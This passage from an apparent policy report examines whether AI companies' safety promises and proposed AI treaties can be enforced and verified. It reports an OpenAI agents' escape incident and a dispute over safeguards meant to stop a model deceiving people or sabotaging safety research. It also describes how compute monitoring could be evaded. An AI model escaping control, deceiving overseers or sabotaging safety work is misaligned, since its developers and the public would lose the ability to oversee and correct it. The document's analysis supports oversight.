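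The public still can't see everything. Companies send summaries of the risks from their internal use of models to California's Office of Emergency Services, which keeps them confidential. Companies must also report critical safety incidents to that office, usually within 15 days, but the theft of model weights counts only if it leads to death or injury. A company would not have to tell the state under this rule if a foreign intelligence service stole its model but had not yet hurt anyone with it.

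The California Legislature set a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, including for a company's failure to follow its own framework. Only the attorney general can bring a case, and the penalty depends on the violation's severity, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Lawmakers had reduced the maximum from $10 million, a California State Assembly committee analysis shows. An earlier draft would have required companies to commission audits of whether they followed their own safety protocols. According to another California State Assembly analysis, the requirement would not have started until 2030, to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow. The final law doesn't require audits.

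New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is similar. Large developers must publish their safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours, and they face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 also banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The legislature and Hochul removed that ban, which was a rule about outcomes, during negotiations.

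The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce the risks of those models. Providers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter promise to proceed with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover.

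California requires developers to disclose information to the public, while the European Union requires similar disclosures to regulators, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). Regulators can see details that would be unsafe to publish, but independent groups can't check disclosures that only regulators receive.

### The first alleged breach

The California law was about a month old when a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking it. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the accusation concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model that OpenAI rated High for cybersecurity. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards to keep such a model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without them.

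OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only for a model that could also work independently for long periods. It called the wording "ambiguous" and had explained its interpretation in the model's safety report. It also admitted that it had no definitive way to measure this kind of autonomy, so it relied on indirect tests and the judgement of its experts. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

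The Midas Project could make its case because both the framework and the safety report were public. But the dispute shows that a commitment can be hard to enforce when its trigger can't be measured. Under OpenAI's interpretation, the state would have to prove that the model had a capability that OpenAI itself couldn't measure directly. Under the Midas Project's interpretation, the state would only have to show that the safeguards were missing.

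Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that wrote it. A similar rule for safety frameworks would give companies a reason to write them clearly, but it is uncertain whether a court would apply one. The attorney general's office would not tell Nolan whether it was investigating.

### California's suit against OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in. The title page of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not Senate Bill 53. The office's *California AG's Legal Advisory on the Application of Existing Laws to AI* explains that the unfair competition law covers "unlawful, unfair, or fraudulent" business practices. That law can therefore apply to a misleading safety promise even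 if the promise was voluntary.

Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models in secure environments under constant oversight, but broke its own internal policies, missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it days later. He wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from those practices (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). OpenAI's spokesman answered that the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem. He also said the suit singled out OpenAI over a challenge that "every major AI lab" had identified (The Straits Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

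The state has legal powers that researchers such as Wang and colleagues lack, and it served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI in September, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). According to the complaint, OpenAI told the state during the investigation that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. But Bonta complains that the company answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. If that is accurate, even a state can struggle to find out whether a company kept its word. A court can order a company to hand over more, but that may take months or years, and by then the company will have replaced the models.

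Four days before Bonta sued, four advocacy groups filed Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that the groups want to halt the development of new models. If the case proceeds, the groups may be able to demand internal documents from all five companies, including some that no regulator has asked for.

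### Whether enforcement makes companies promise less

A company that can be fined for breaking a promise has a reason not to make it. Suppose a promise earns a company $2 million in goodwill, and outsiders have a 50% chance of discovering a breach, which would cost the company $4 million in lost reputation. If $b$ is the probability that the company will break the promise and $F$ is the fine in millions of dollars, making the promise pays when

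$$2 > 0.5 \times b \times (4 + F)$$

With no fine, the company gains from any promise it isn't certain to break. A $1 million fine deters it from making promises it is more than 80% likely to break, and a $10 million fine deters it from making those it is more than 29% likely to break. Losing some of these promises would do no harm, since people shouldn't rely on a promise that a company will probably break. But a company would also drop promises that it could keep but doesn't want to.

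On these figures, California's penalty is too small to explain much of why companies recently weakened their promises, and the dates also suggest other causes. Google DeepMind made its promises depend on its competitors in February 2025, seven months before California passed the law. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause less than two months after the law took effect. That timing looks more suspicious, but Anthropic blamed competition and had good reason to.

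Companies' responses to Europe's much larger fines are better evidence for the argument. Meta refused to sign the code of practice in July 2025, saying it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. Meta had already signed the Seoul pledge, which was more sweeping than most of the code but carried no penalty. xAI signed only the code's chapter on safety and security. However, Meta's refusal covered the whole code, including its chapter on copyright, so it wasn't necessarily about safety.

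Enforcement can also make companies promise more. California's law requires large developers without a framework to write one, whereas many companies that signed the Seoul pledge had still not published one by December 2025. OpenAI's framework was already legally binding when the company announced that Astra might be Critical, with the restrictions this entailed.

The law probably affects what kinds of promises companies make more than how many they make. A company's lawyers can readily approve a promise to publish a risk report every six months, because the company controls whether it publishes one, but they will be much more reluctant to approve a promise that the risk will stay low.

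## Arms control agreements that could and could not be kept

Governments have promised to limit dangerous weapons for much longer than companies have promised to limit AI, and we now know from archives and courts how some of those promises turned out. Governments can rarely sue one another for internal documents, so they have also had to find their own ways of checking each other's compliance.

### Submarines and merchant crews

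The London submarine protocol of 1936 prohibited submarines from sinking a merchant ship before putting its passengers and crew in a place of safety. The ship's own lifeboats counted as a place of safety only if land or another vessel was near enough to make the people in them safe in the prevailing weather. The rule made exceptions for ships that persistently refused to stop or that resisted a search.

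The United States, France, Britain, Italy and Japan signed the protocol that November, as *Submarine and Place of Safety* records, and Germany joined them. British ministers had high hopes. The House of Commons had already heard that Germany had agreed never to return to the unrestricted submarine warfare of the First World War (Hansard, 1935).

A surface warship could comply by taking the captured ship's crew on board or putting some of its own sailors on that ship. A submarine barely had room for its own crew and had few sailors to spare. In 1932 a writer for the U.S. Naval Institute pointed out that an ordinary submarine could not, on its own, provide a place of safety in the open sea. A submarine also had to surface to search a ship, which exposed its thin hull to gunfire and gave the ship time to radio for help.

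When war came in 1939, Britain made compliance more dangerous, and Germany soon stopped trying to comply. In its judgment on Karl Dönitz, the admiral who commanded Germany's submarines, the Nuremberg tribunal found that Britain had armed its merchant ships and told them to report any submarine they saw (text hosted on the history website PHDN). On 1 October 1939, Britain announced that it had also ordered them to ram submarines if possible.

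Germany's rules at the start of the war came almost word for word from the protocol, according to Dönitz. On 21 September it ordered attacks on all ships sailing at night without lights in the English Channel. On 17 October Dönitz ordered his submarines to attack all enemy merchant ships without warning, on the ground that they would probably resist. In January 1940 Germany allowed its submarines to sink most neutral ships without warning near enemy coasts, wherever it could pretend a mine had sunk them.

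The Allies did much the same. In May 1940 the British Admiralty announced that its forces would sink every vessel they found at night in the Skagerrak, the strait between Denmark and Norway. The United States waged unrestricted submarine warfare in the Pacific from the day it entered the war in December 1941.

Dönitz's lawyers argued that a submarine's safety came first and that aircraft had made rescue impossible. According to PHDN's copy of the judgment, the tribunal answered, "This may be so, but the Protocol is explicit." It required a commander who could not rescue a ship's crew to let the ship go. The judges found that Dönitz had violated the protocol by forbidding rescues and by having neutral ships sunk without warning in the war zones Germany had declared. They did not hold him guilty for attacks on armed British merchant ships. They also did not base his sentence on his breaches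 of the submarine rules, because of what the British and Americans had done.

The tribunal's reasoning would apply equally to Anthropic's old promise to pause. A commander who lacked the required safeguard could always refrain from acting, so the rule could be kept. But a navy that kept it would have lost most of the submarine's value against enemy trade. Governments accepted the rule in peacetime, when it was no burden, and three of the main parties abandoned it once it became one. None of them repealed it, and lagen.nu's *Procès-verbal on Submarine Warfare of the Treaty of London, 1936* (1936) still lists it as in force, with 53 parties.

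### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. To comply, a state only has to refrain from these activities. The United States had already ended its offensive programme in 1969.

The treaty has no inspection system. The Soviet Union agreed to support it only after Britain and the United States agreed to drop the verification provisions. American officials had thought it unlikely that Moscow would accept any on-site checks, according to Cross (2021), and the chief American negotiator called the result a "gentleman's agreement".

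The Soviet leadership meanwhile decided to expand its own programme. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) dates that decision to between 1969 and 1971, and the start of the new programme to about 1972, the year the Soviet Union signed the treaty. The aim was to use genetic engineering to make bacteria and viruses better suited to war than natural ones. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation.

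Outsiders learned the details mainly from Biopreparat's scientists, some of whom defected. In May 1990, Britain and the United States formally accused the Soviet Union of breaking the treaty. A Biopreparat official, Ken Alibek, brought the written Soviet denial to Victor Karpov, a deputy foreign minister. Karpov replied that he knew "that none of what is written here is true", according to a presentation by CISSM (2019), a security research centre at the University of Maryland. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992, but under Vladimir Putin, senior Russian officials have gone back to saying the programme was purely defensive.

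The Soviet Union could have kept this promise but chose not to. The treaty's design still mattered, because it gave other states no regular way to detect the cheating, which went on for about twenty years.

It proved difficult to add inspectors to the treaty later. According to UnHerd (2022), Britain, Russia and the United States agreed in 1992 to visit one another's sites, and the visits left American companies wary of exposing their trade secrets. A decade of work on a verification system for the treaty collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

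The technology makes the problem worse because, as *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) notes, the same fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological agents. A state that has fully obeyed the ban would therefore struggle to prove it, so even an honest government's promise is only a declaration.

### Missed deadlines for chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and has inspectors. States that declared stockpiles had to destroy them by April 2007, or by April 2012 with the longest extension allowed. Russia and the United States, which had by far the largest stockpiles, missed both dates. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States on 7 July 2023.

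The OPCW, which runs inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, announced that it had verified the destruction of all 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons that the treaty's members had declared (OPCW, 2023). The work took 26 years instead of ten.

Both governments knew how to destroy a nerve gas shell safely, but they underestimated how long it would take to build and pay for the plants and to overcome local opposition to burning poison gas nearby. They could have kept the original promise if it had covered fewer weapons or set a later deadline.

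The treaty survived the missed deadlines, and inspection probably helped. Inspectors could count the remaining shells and watch the total fall, so other members could see that Russia and the United States were late but still destroying their weapons. Neither country also had much reason to cheat by keeping old stock. The Department of War's *US Completes Chemical Weapons Stockpile Destruction Operations* calls the American stockpile "obsolete".

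The achievement covers only declared weapons. Inspectors can watch a government destroy the shells it admits to having, but confirming that it has no others is much harder. The OPCW's announcement refers to recent uses of toxic chemicals as weapons. Four countries also remain outside the treaty: Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan (Rozei, 2023, *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction*).

### What the Warsaw Pact's war plans showed

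After German unification in 1990, researchers could compare Brezhnev's no-first-use pledge with about 25,000 files from the East German army, which would have fought alongside Soviet forces.

*By Blood, Not Ballots* (Boll, 1994) describes the war plans and exercises of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance. The Pact planned to advance through West Germany along at least five routes and reach the Spanish border in about 35 days. The East German part of the attack could draw on 78 to 90 battlefield nuclear weapons, and planners had already chosen targets for first use. In a 1989 exercise, staff officers simulated 76 nuclear strikes on the West German region of Schleswig-Holstein. Soviet and East German forces simulated another nuclear attack in June 1990, eight years after the Soviet Union pledged not to use nuclear weapons first.

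Former Soviet officers gave a less damning account than the one in these files. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) presents the results of interviews that a Pentagon contractor held with them as the Soviet Union was collapsing. The officers said that a no-first-use policy had been in effect since the mid-1970s. The contractor's analysts thought that readers of the East German files had confused a first strike with pre-emption, in which a state fires because it sees its enemy preparing to fire. The exercises assumed that NATO would start the preparations.

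Other evidence partly supports the officers. The CIA judged that Soviet leaders would approve using nuclear weapons first only to pre-empt a large NATO strike or to prevent general defeat. Fritz Streletz, an East German general, repeated in a 1987 letter to the country's leader, Erich Honecker, that the Warsaw Pact would never use nuclear weapons first (*Letter, Fritz Streletz to Comrade Erich Honecker*). He was writing to his own head of state, so he had less reason than a diplomat to say this only to impress an audience.

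However, a state that fires because it thinks its enemy is about to fire has still fired first. According to the interviews, Brezhnev had renounced pre-emption in 1980, but the officers interviewed had an obvious interest in presenting their side as defensive. Boll found nothing in the files about how leaders would have authorised a nuclear strike, and he thought that some of the exercises might have been intended to frighten NATO. The plans prove that the Soviet Union was ready to break its pledge, but because the war never came, no archive can show whether it would have.

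Russia dropped the policy in its military doctrine of November 1993, according to NTI's *Russia's 2000 Military Doctrine*. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Unworried by Russian Nuclear Stance* reported that US Secretary of State Warren Christopher told senators the change hardly mattered because American officials had never believed the promise.

### Missiles that inspectors could count

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 did much better. The United States and the Soviet Union promised to give up all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By the 1991 deadline, they had destroyed nearly 2,700.

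The promise was well suited to verification. Missiles are large enough that inspectors could count them and watch crews crush, burn or explode them. Because the treaty banned the whole class, a single missile found after the deadline would prove a violation. Each side also sent inspectors to live outside one of the other's missile factories and check what came out.

The right to inspect lasted only thirteen years, until 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile, which Russia denied. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019, as HCSS (2024), a research centre in The Hague, notes. Inspectors might have settled the dispute, but they had only ever had access to certain sites, and Russia might have tested the missile elsewhere.

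Inspection would not have removed every reason for the United States to leave. The treaty had never bound China, which built many missiles of the kind the United States had given up. The United States could still have kept its promise, but doing so became less attractive as China armed.

### Leaving the landmine treaty

The European countries that decided in 2025 to leave the landmine treaty had a similar reason. The 1997 treaty bans anti-personnel mines, which a person's footstep sets off. Its members had shown they could comply. Finland, for example, had destroyed about a million mines.

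In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they were leaving the Mine Ban Treaty. All five border Russia, which never joined the treaty and had used mines extensively since invading Ukraine in 2022. Their governments argued that they might need mines to slow an invasion.

The five governments left because they had come to think that the rule put their countries in danger, not because complying had become harder. They used the treaty's own exit, which requires six months' notice, so they at least told everyone that their promise was ending. The Soviet Union stayed in the biological weapons treaty and cheated, which left other states relying on a ban that it was ignoring.

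### Why an honest state may refuse inspectors

The missile and chemical treaties had inspectors, and members kept at least the central promise for many years. But in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) explain that even a state with nothing to hide may refuse inspections, because an inspector who checks a military base for banned weapons also learns how to attack it.

In a model of arms control, one state may arm in secret, and a second state wants to prevent this. The second state can attack, build up its own forces or offer a deal. Under a deal, the first state stays unarmed and gets better terms in their dispute. Both save the cost of an arms race or a war, and this saving is the surplus that makes a deal worthwhile.

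The deal lasts only if the first state gains nothing by cheating. In slightly simplified notation, it will comply if

$$\delta\left[\lambda + \tau(1-\lambda)\right]S \;\geq\; \delta\lambda G - k$$

Here $\lambda$ is the chance that one round of secret arming succeeds, and $\tau$ is the chance that the other state detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. $S$ is the surplus, $G$ is what the cheating state would gain from the new weapons, $k$ is the cost of trying, and $\delta$ is how much the next round matters compared with this one. The cheating state loses the deal's benefits if the other state catches it, and also if it succeeds, because it then reveals the weapons to demand better terms.

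Suppose the surplus is 10, a state that cheats successfully gains weapons worth 40 to it, and each attempt uses resources worth 1 and has a 20% chance of success. If we ignore the small discount for one round, an attempt is worth 0.2 × 40 − 1 = 7. To deter it, the other state needs at least a 62.5% chance of detecting it. If the weapons took longer to build and each attempt had only a 10% chance of success, a 22% chance of detection would be enough. Weapons that are slow to build and easy to detect are therefore easier to limit.

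If spies and satellites can detect enough, the two states don't need inspectors. If not, the first state can admit inspectors to raise $\tau$. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspectors learned nothing militarily useful, some level of inspection would make a deal possible however tempting it was to cheat. With perfect inspection, the second state would learn of any cheating at once and could respond as well as it could have without a deal, and both states would still save the cost of arming.

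Inspectors learn things of military use, which limits how much inspection a state can safely accept. Suppose everything in dispute is worth 100, and the inspected state could expect about 52 if it threw the inspectors out and armed openly. A deal must give it at least that much, so the other state can get at most 48. If what the inspectors have seen would make an attack worth more than 48 to the other state, it will do better to attack.

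Say an attack would be worth 35 without any inspection, and 30 times $\tau$ more with it. The safe limit is then

$$35 + 30\tau \leq 48, \quad \text{that is,} \quad \tau \leq 43\%$$

The deal needs an inspection level of at least 62.5%, so no level is both thorough enough for one state and safe enough for the other. The two states can't reach a deal even though both would be better off with one, and even if neither plans to cheat. If the negotiators designed inspections that revealed half as much, the highest safe level would rise to 87%, and any level between 62.5% and 87% would work.

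How hard this is depends on the weapon and on what surrounds it. Coe and Vaynman compare two ways of stopping a state from building a nuclear bomb. Inspectors can monitor the production of nuclear material at a few large, slow plants. Turning that material into a weapon is a smaller and quicker job that could take place on many military bases, so checking for it would expose far more secrets. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) consider technologies with both civilian and military uses, which are especially hard to inspect when the two uses look alike and share buildings.

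### Iraq, Britain and the missile factories

Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three periods of military competition that together account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. One of their cases is Iraq, which had suspended its programmes to build weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors.

Saddam Hussein had good reason to fear weapons inspections. The United States was supporting plots to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. The office that had hidden Iraq's weapons programmes also ran his personal security, so anyone who investigated the concealment would learn how he was protected. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but inspecting them would also have revealed his security arrangements.

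Captured recordings show Saddam and his officials discussing whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime, and most of the obstruction took place at sites where inspection might have done so. American leaders took this obstruction as a sign that Iraq still had weapons. Coe and Vaynman argue that the 2003 war would not have happened without this conflict between transparency and security. That is probably too strong, since Saddam planned to restart the weapons programmes once sanctions ended and some American officials wanted to remove him anyway. But the case still shows that a government can be telling the truth and be unable to prove it without putting itself at risk.

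Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build in an open shipyard, so ordinary spying could detect cheating. Civilian aircraft factories could switch to making bombers, and only inspectors could have kept track of what they built. Britain opposed inspections partly because its own military stocks were low. The First Lord of the Admiralty worried that inspections would reveal the "bareness of the cupboard" and that France might then stop trusting Britain's promise to defend it.

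The conflict between inspection and secrecy eased during the INF Treaty negotiations. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime anywhere". The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realised that they couldn't accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology and radar. In the second round, the Americans suggested constant monitoring at a single factory, with a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving it was of the banned type but not how the permitted ones worked. The Soviet Union might still have hidden some violations, but the United States judged the remaining risk acceptable.

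### Objections to the theory

Some critics think the theory takes for granted that states want a deal. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank that is sceptical of arms control, argues that hostile states won't limit weapons they consider critical to their goals, with or without inspectors. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* is less pessimistic but agrees that both sides must first be open to a deal. In the model, a deal always leaves a surplus to share because arming and fighting are wasteful, but a government that expects to win an arms race outright may not see it that way.

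Maurer (2018) argues in *The Purposes of Arms Control* that governments negotiate to gain an advantage over the other side, as well as to disarm or make war less likely. Coe and Vaynman reply that a government that wants superiority should still prefer to get it cheaply, through a treaty. They are right, but the other side has to agree to be inferior, and it may refuse for reasons unrelated to inspections.

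The National Institute for Public Policy also complains that Washington is reluctant to call out violations because doing so might endanger the negotiations. This is a more serious problem for the model, in which the other state always responds to cheating it detects. If it responds only half the time, a 90% chance of detection deters cheating about as well as a 45% chance would if it always responded. More intrusive inspections would increase the danger to the inspected state without solving this problem. An analysis in War on the Rocks concludes, more hopefully, that states can make agreements in tense times as well as calm ones and that people often misunderstand the effects of violations.

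Another difficulty is that nobody can calculate how much detection is enough. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered to allow three inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Inspectors were necessary because instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. Each number reflected how much doubt that government would tolerate, and as Daley points out, neither came from a seismologist. The two sides settled for banning tests everywhere except underground, where a ban would have required inspectors.

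Coe and Vaynman think that domestic opponents can block treaties mainly because safe inspections are too weak to satisfy them. The INF Treaty suggests that domestic politics can also affect whether leaders consider inspections safe. Soviet political leaders came to believe that their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence, and then decided that the inspections were safe enough. The new sensor helped, but so did new leaders willing to overrule the army. According to the New Books Network, Vaynman's 2026 book *Enemies in Agreement* argues that uncertainty caused by political change at home can make agreements possible.

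The Biological Weapons Convention does not fit the theory well. States could not detect cheating from outside and had no inspectors, so the model predicts no deal, yet more than 180 states have joined. The best explanation is that most of them did not want the weapons and so gave up little by signing. The model's prediction was accurate for the Soviet Union, the one government known to have wanted the weapons badly, which signed the treaty and cheated.

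Better technology may not resolve the conflict either. Satellites made the first agreements on long-range nuclear missiles possible in the 1970s because each side could count the other's launch silos without sending anyone in. But Daley warns that software better at spotting violations is also better at extracting secrets from whatever inspectors bring home. A government deciding what to reveal has to consider what its rival could learn from the same records ten years later.

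## What AI treaty proposals would have to detect

The INF Treaty worked well for years partly because inspectors could count missiles. Inspectors under an AI treaty would also need something to count, and most proposals are based on computing power rather than the finished model, which is only a file. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months, and the chips need a building and a lot of electricity.

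*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), an early draft treaty, proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development and borrowed principles from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends a milder approach that would let developers exceed a compute threshold if they accepted audits of their models, security and governance.

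### The cap on training

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a much more detailed draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Each state would promise not to build artificial superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test a model for that ability. Scher and colleagues would still prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, so the draft limits things that inspectors can measure.

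| Activity | Limit | Rule above the limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training a new model | $10^{22}$ operations | The state reports the run in advance, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve it |
| Training a new model | $10^{24}$ operations | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model | $10^{23}$ operations | Banned |
| Keeping chips together | 16 H100s or the equivalent | The chips must be in a registered, monitored facility within 120 days |

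Sixteen H100s, which are AI chips designed by NVIDIA, cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would have to register anything. On optimistic assumptions about speed, an unregistered cluster of that size would take a week to reach the lower limit of $10^{22}$ operations and two years to reach the ban at $10^{24}$.

DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, took about three times as many operations to train as the draft's cap would allow. The draft also bans research that would make training much more efficient, requires monitoring of chip factories, and gives the United States and China a veto over changes to the rules. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for this does not exist yet, and suggest starting with transparency measures and adding restrictions in stages.

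### The superintelligence statement and the red lines

Their draft is one attempt to turn a much shorter demand into rules. In October 2025, tens of thousands of people, including many researchers, began signing a statement that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be built safely and kept under control, and the public strongly supported building it. The statement sets no threshold and provides for no inspectors. A government that adopted it word for word could refrain from building superintelligence, but would have no agreed way to tell when a developer had come too close.

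The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched at the United Nations in September 2025, asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do. With less than four weeks left, they have not agreed on any and will almost certainly miss the deadline. Stanciuc (2026), in *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, reports that Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, was still asking for red lines in September 2026. *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (Arete News, 2026) reports that he also wanted independent verification.

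Later that month, the *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), from CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect, urged governments to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems. On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). That deadline would be almost eleven months after the date in the original call.

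Governments could have met the deadline for some red lines. For example, a promise never to let AI launch a nuclear weapon requires only restraint. A limit on recursive self-improvement is much harder to meet, because somebody would have to find out what research a company's models were doing.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in November

When Xi Jinping visited the White House in September 2026, he urged Donald Trump to keep AI under human control and Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). After they met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front*.

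The most specific claim came from US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who said that Trump and Xi had agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans. He called the agreement one of the major achievements of the trip (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). But Voice of America did not find it in any written statement released after the talks. Bessent's own words, in The News International's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026), referred to decisions made by "SI", meaning superintelligence, so it is unclear whether the agreement covers the simpler AI that armies already use.

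Neither government has explained how the agreement will work, according to the headline of *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). A written text would still have to define "involved". An officer who studies one target for an hour is involved in the decision to strike it, and so, arguably, is an officer who approves a hundred targets a minute. An inspector could watch officers in a command centre approve every strike, but the army could change the software the next day. Few armies would let a foreign inspector in anyway, because of what else the inspector would learn. Both countries could keep this promise, but neither could prove that it had, so for now the promise is declaratory, like a no-first-use pledge.

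### What inspectors could see

According to CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI*, the UN's Scientific Advisory Board has described AI verification as the ability to confirm independently how developers train a system, what it can do and whether they have tested it properly. Inspectors for a treaty like the one Scher and colleagues propose would need to track five things, some far easier to detect than others.

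| Target | Visibility | Methods that exist | Prototypes | Ideas |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New chips | High | Factory inspections, sales records | Chips that report their location | Chips that nobody can use without a licence |
| Data centres | High above 10,000 chips, low below 1,000 | Satellite images, electricity records, site visits | Software that searches images for new sites | Sensors that could find small clusters |
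| Training runs at known sites | Medium | Resident inspectors, cameras, power meters | Re-running samples of declared work, monitoring network traffic | Tamper-proof chips that refuse banned work |
| Copied weights | Very low | Spies, informants | Limits on outgoing data, which only slow a theft | Weights that run only on approved chips |
| Research ideas | Very low | Interviews, whistleblowers, resident auditors | AI that reviews research records | Monitoring of all research done by AI |

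New chips are easy to monitor because few companies can make them. NVIDIA designs the vast majority of AI chips, and Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors that go into them. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a registered data centre. China is building its own supply chain, so inspectors would need access there too.

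Chips that companies have already sold are harder to find. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could easily find a data centre with 100,000 H100s and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and think finding fewer than 100 could be quite difficult. Electricity use explains much of the difference. If each chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, 10,000 chips draw 14 megawatts, as much as a small town. A hundred chips draw 140 kilowatts, which would not stand out in an ordinary office building.

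Even if inspectors find nearly all AI chips, the ones they miss could be enough to exceed the draft's cap. Suppose the world has ten million H100s or their equivalent, and inspectors locate 99.9% of them. The missing 10,000 could perform about $3.5 \times 10^{25}$ operations in 100 days, which is 35 times the cap.

### Telling what a chip is doing

Once inspectors have found a data centre, they still have to work out whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six layers of verification for this. One layer uses security features inside the chips, two use separate devices that monitor the chips from outside, and three rely on people, such as whistleblowers. The layers are meant to be largely independent, so that a cheat who defeats one may still fail at another. If each had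 only a 30% chance of exposing a violation, all six together would expose it 88% of the time:

$$1 - 0.7^6 \approx 0.88$$

In practice, a government could defeat several layers of verification at once, because the security service that tampers with a monitoring device can also frighten employees into silence.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) makes pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics and still finds that states could probably verify many kinds of agreement. But much of the equipment needed does not exist in a form that two hostile governments would trust. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that secure monitoring features for chips would take two to five years to develop, and they knew of little progress in the year after that estimate appeared. They propose putting inspectors in the data centres or having the chips switched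 off until such features are ready.

The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, has shown that constant monitoring is possible on a large scale, using more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals around the world. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines which of the agency's tools might suit AI. A seal can show that nobody has touched a container of uranium, but it would not detect a chip in constant legal use switching to illegal work, because nobody has to touch the chip to make the switch.

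Inspectors could deal with this by checking the work itself. The operator would declare everything its chips had done and keep records of each job. Inspectors would rerun a random sample of the jobs on a computer they trusted and compare the results. This would expose false records but not work the operator had left out, so inspectors would also have to measure the chips' total work, perhaps from their power use, and check that the declared jobs added up to it.

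Those measurements would have to be very accurate. In 100 days, 10,000 chips can perform about $3.5 \times 10^{25}$ operations. A banned run of $10^{24}$ operations would take up less than 3% of that total, so an operator could hide it in a 3% measurement error. At a site with 100,000 chips, an error of 0.3% would be enough to hide the same run.

Another approach is to connect the chips with slow cables, which inspectors could do today. Training has usually required chips to exchange far more data than answering questions does, so slow cables would hinder training while allowing ordinary use. They would be less effective against reinforcement learning, one of the main ways developers now improve their models, because the model spends much of its time attempting tasks, which looks a lot like ordinary use.

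### Copied weights and new ideas

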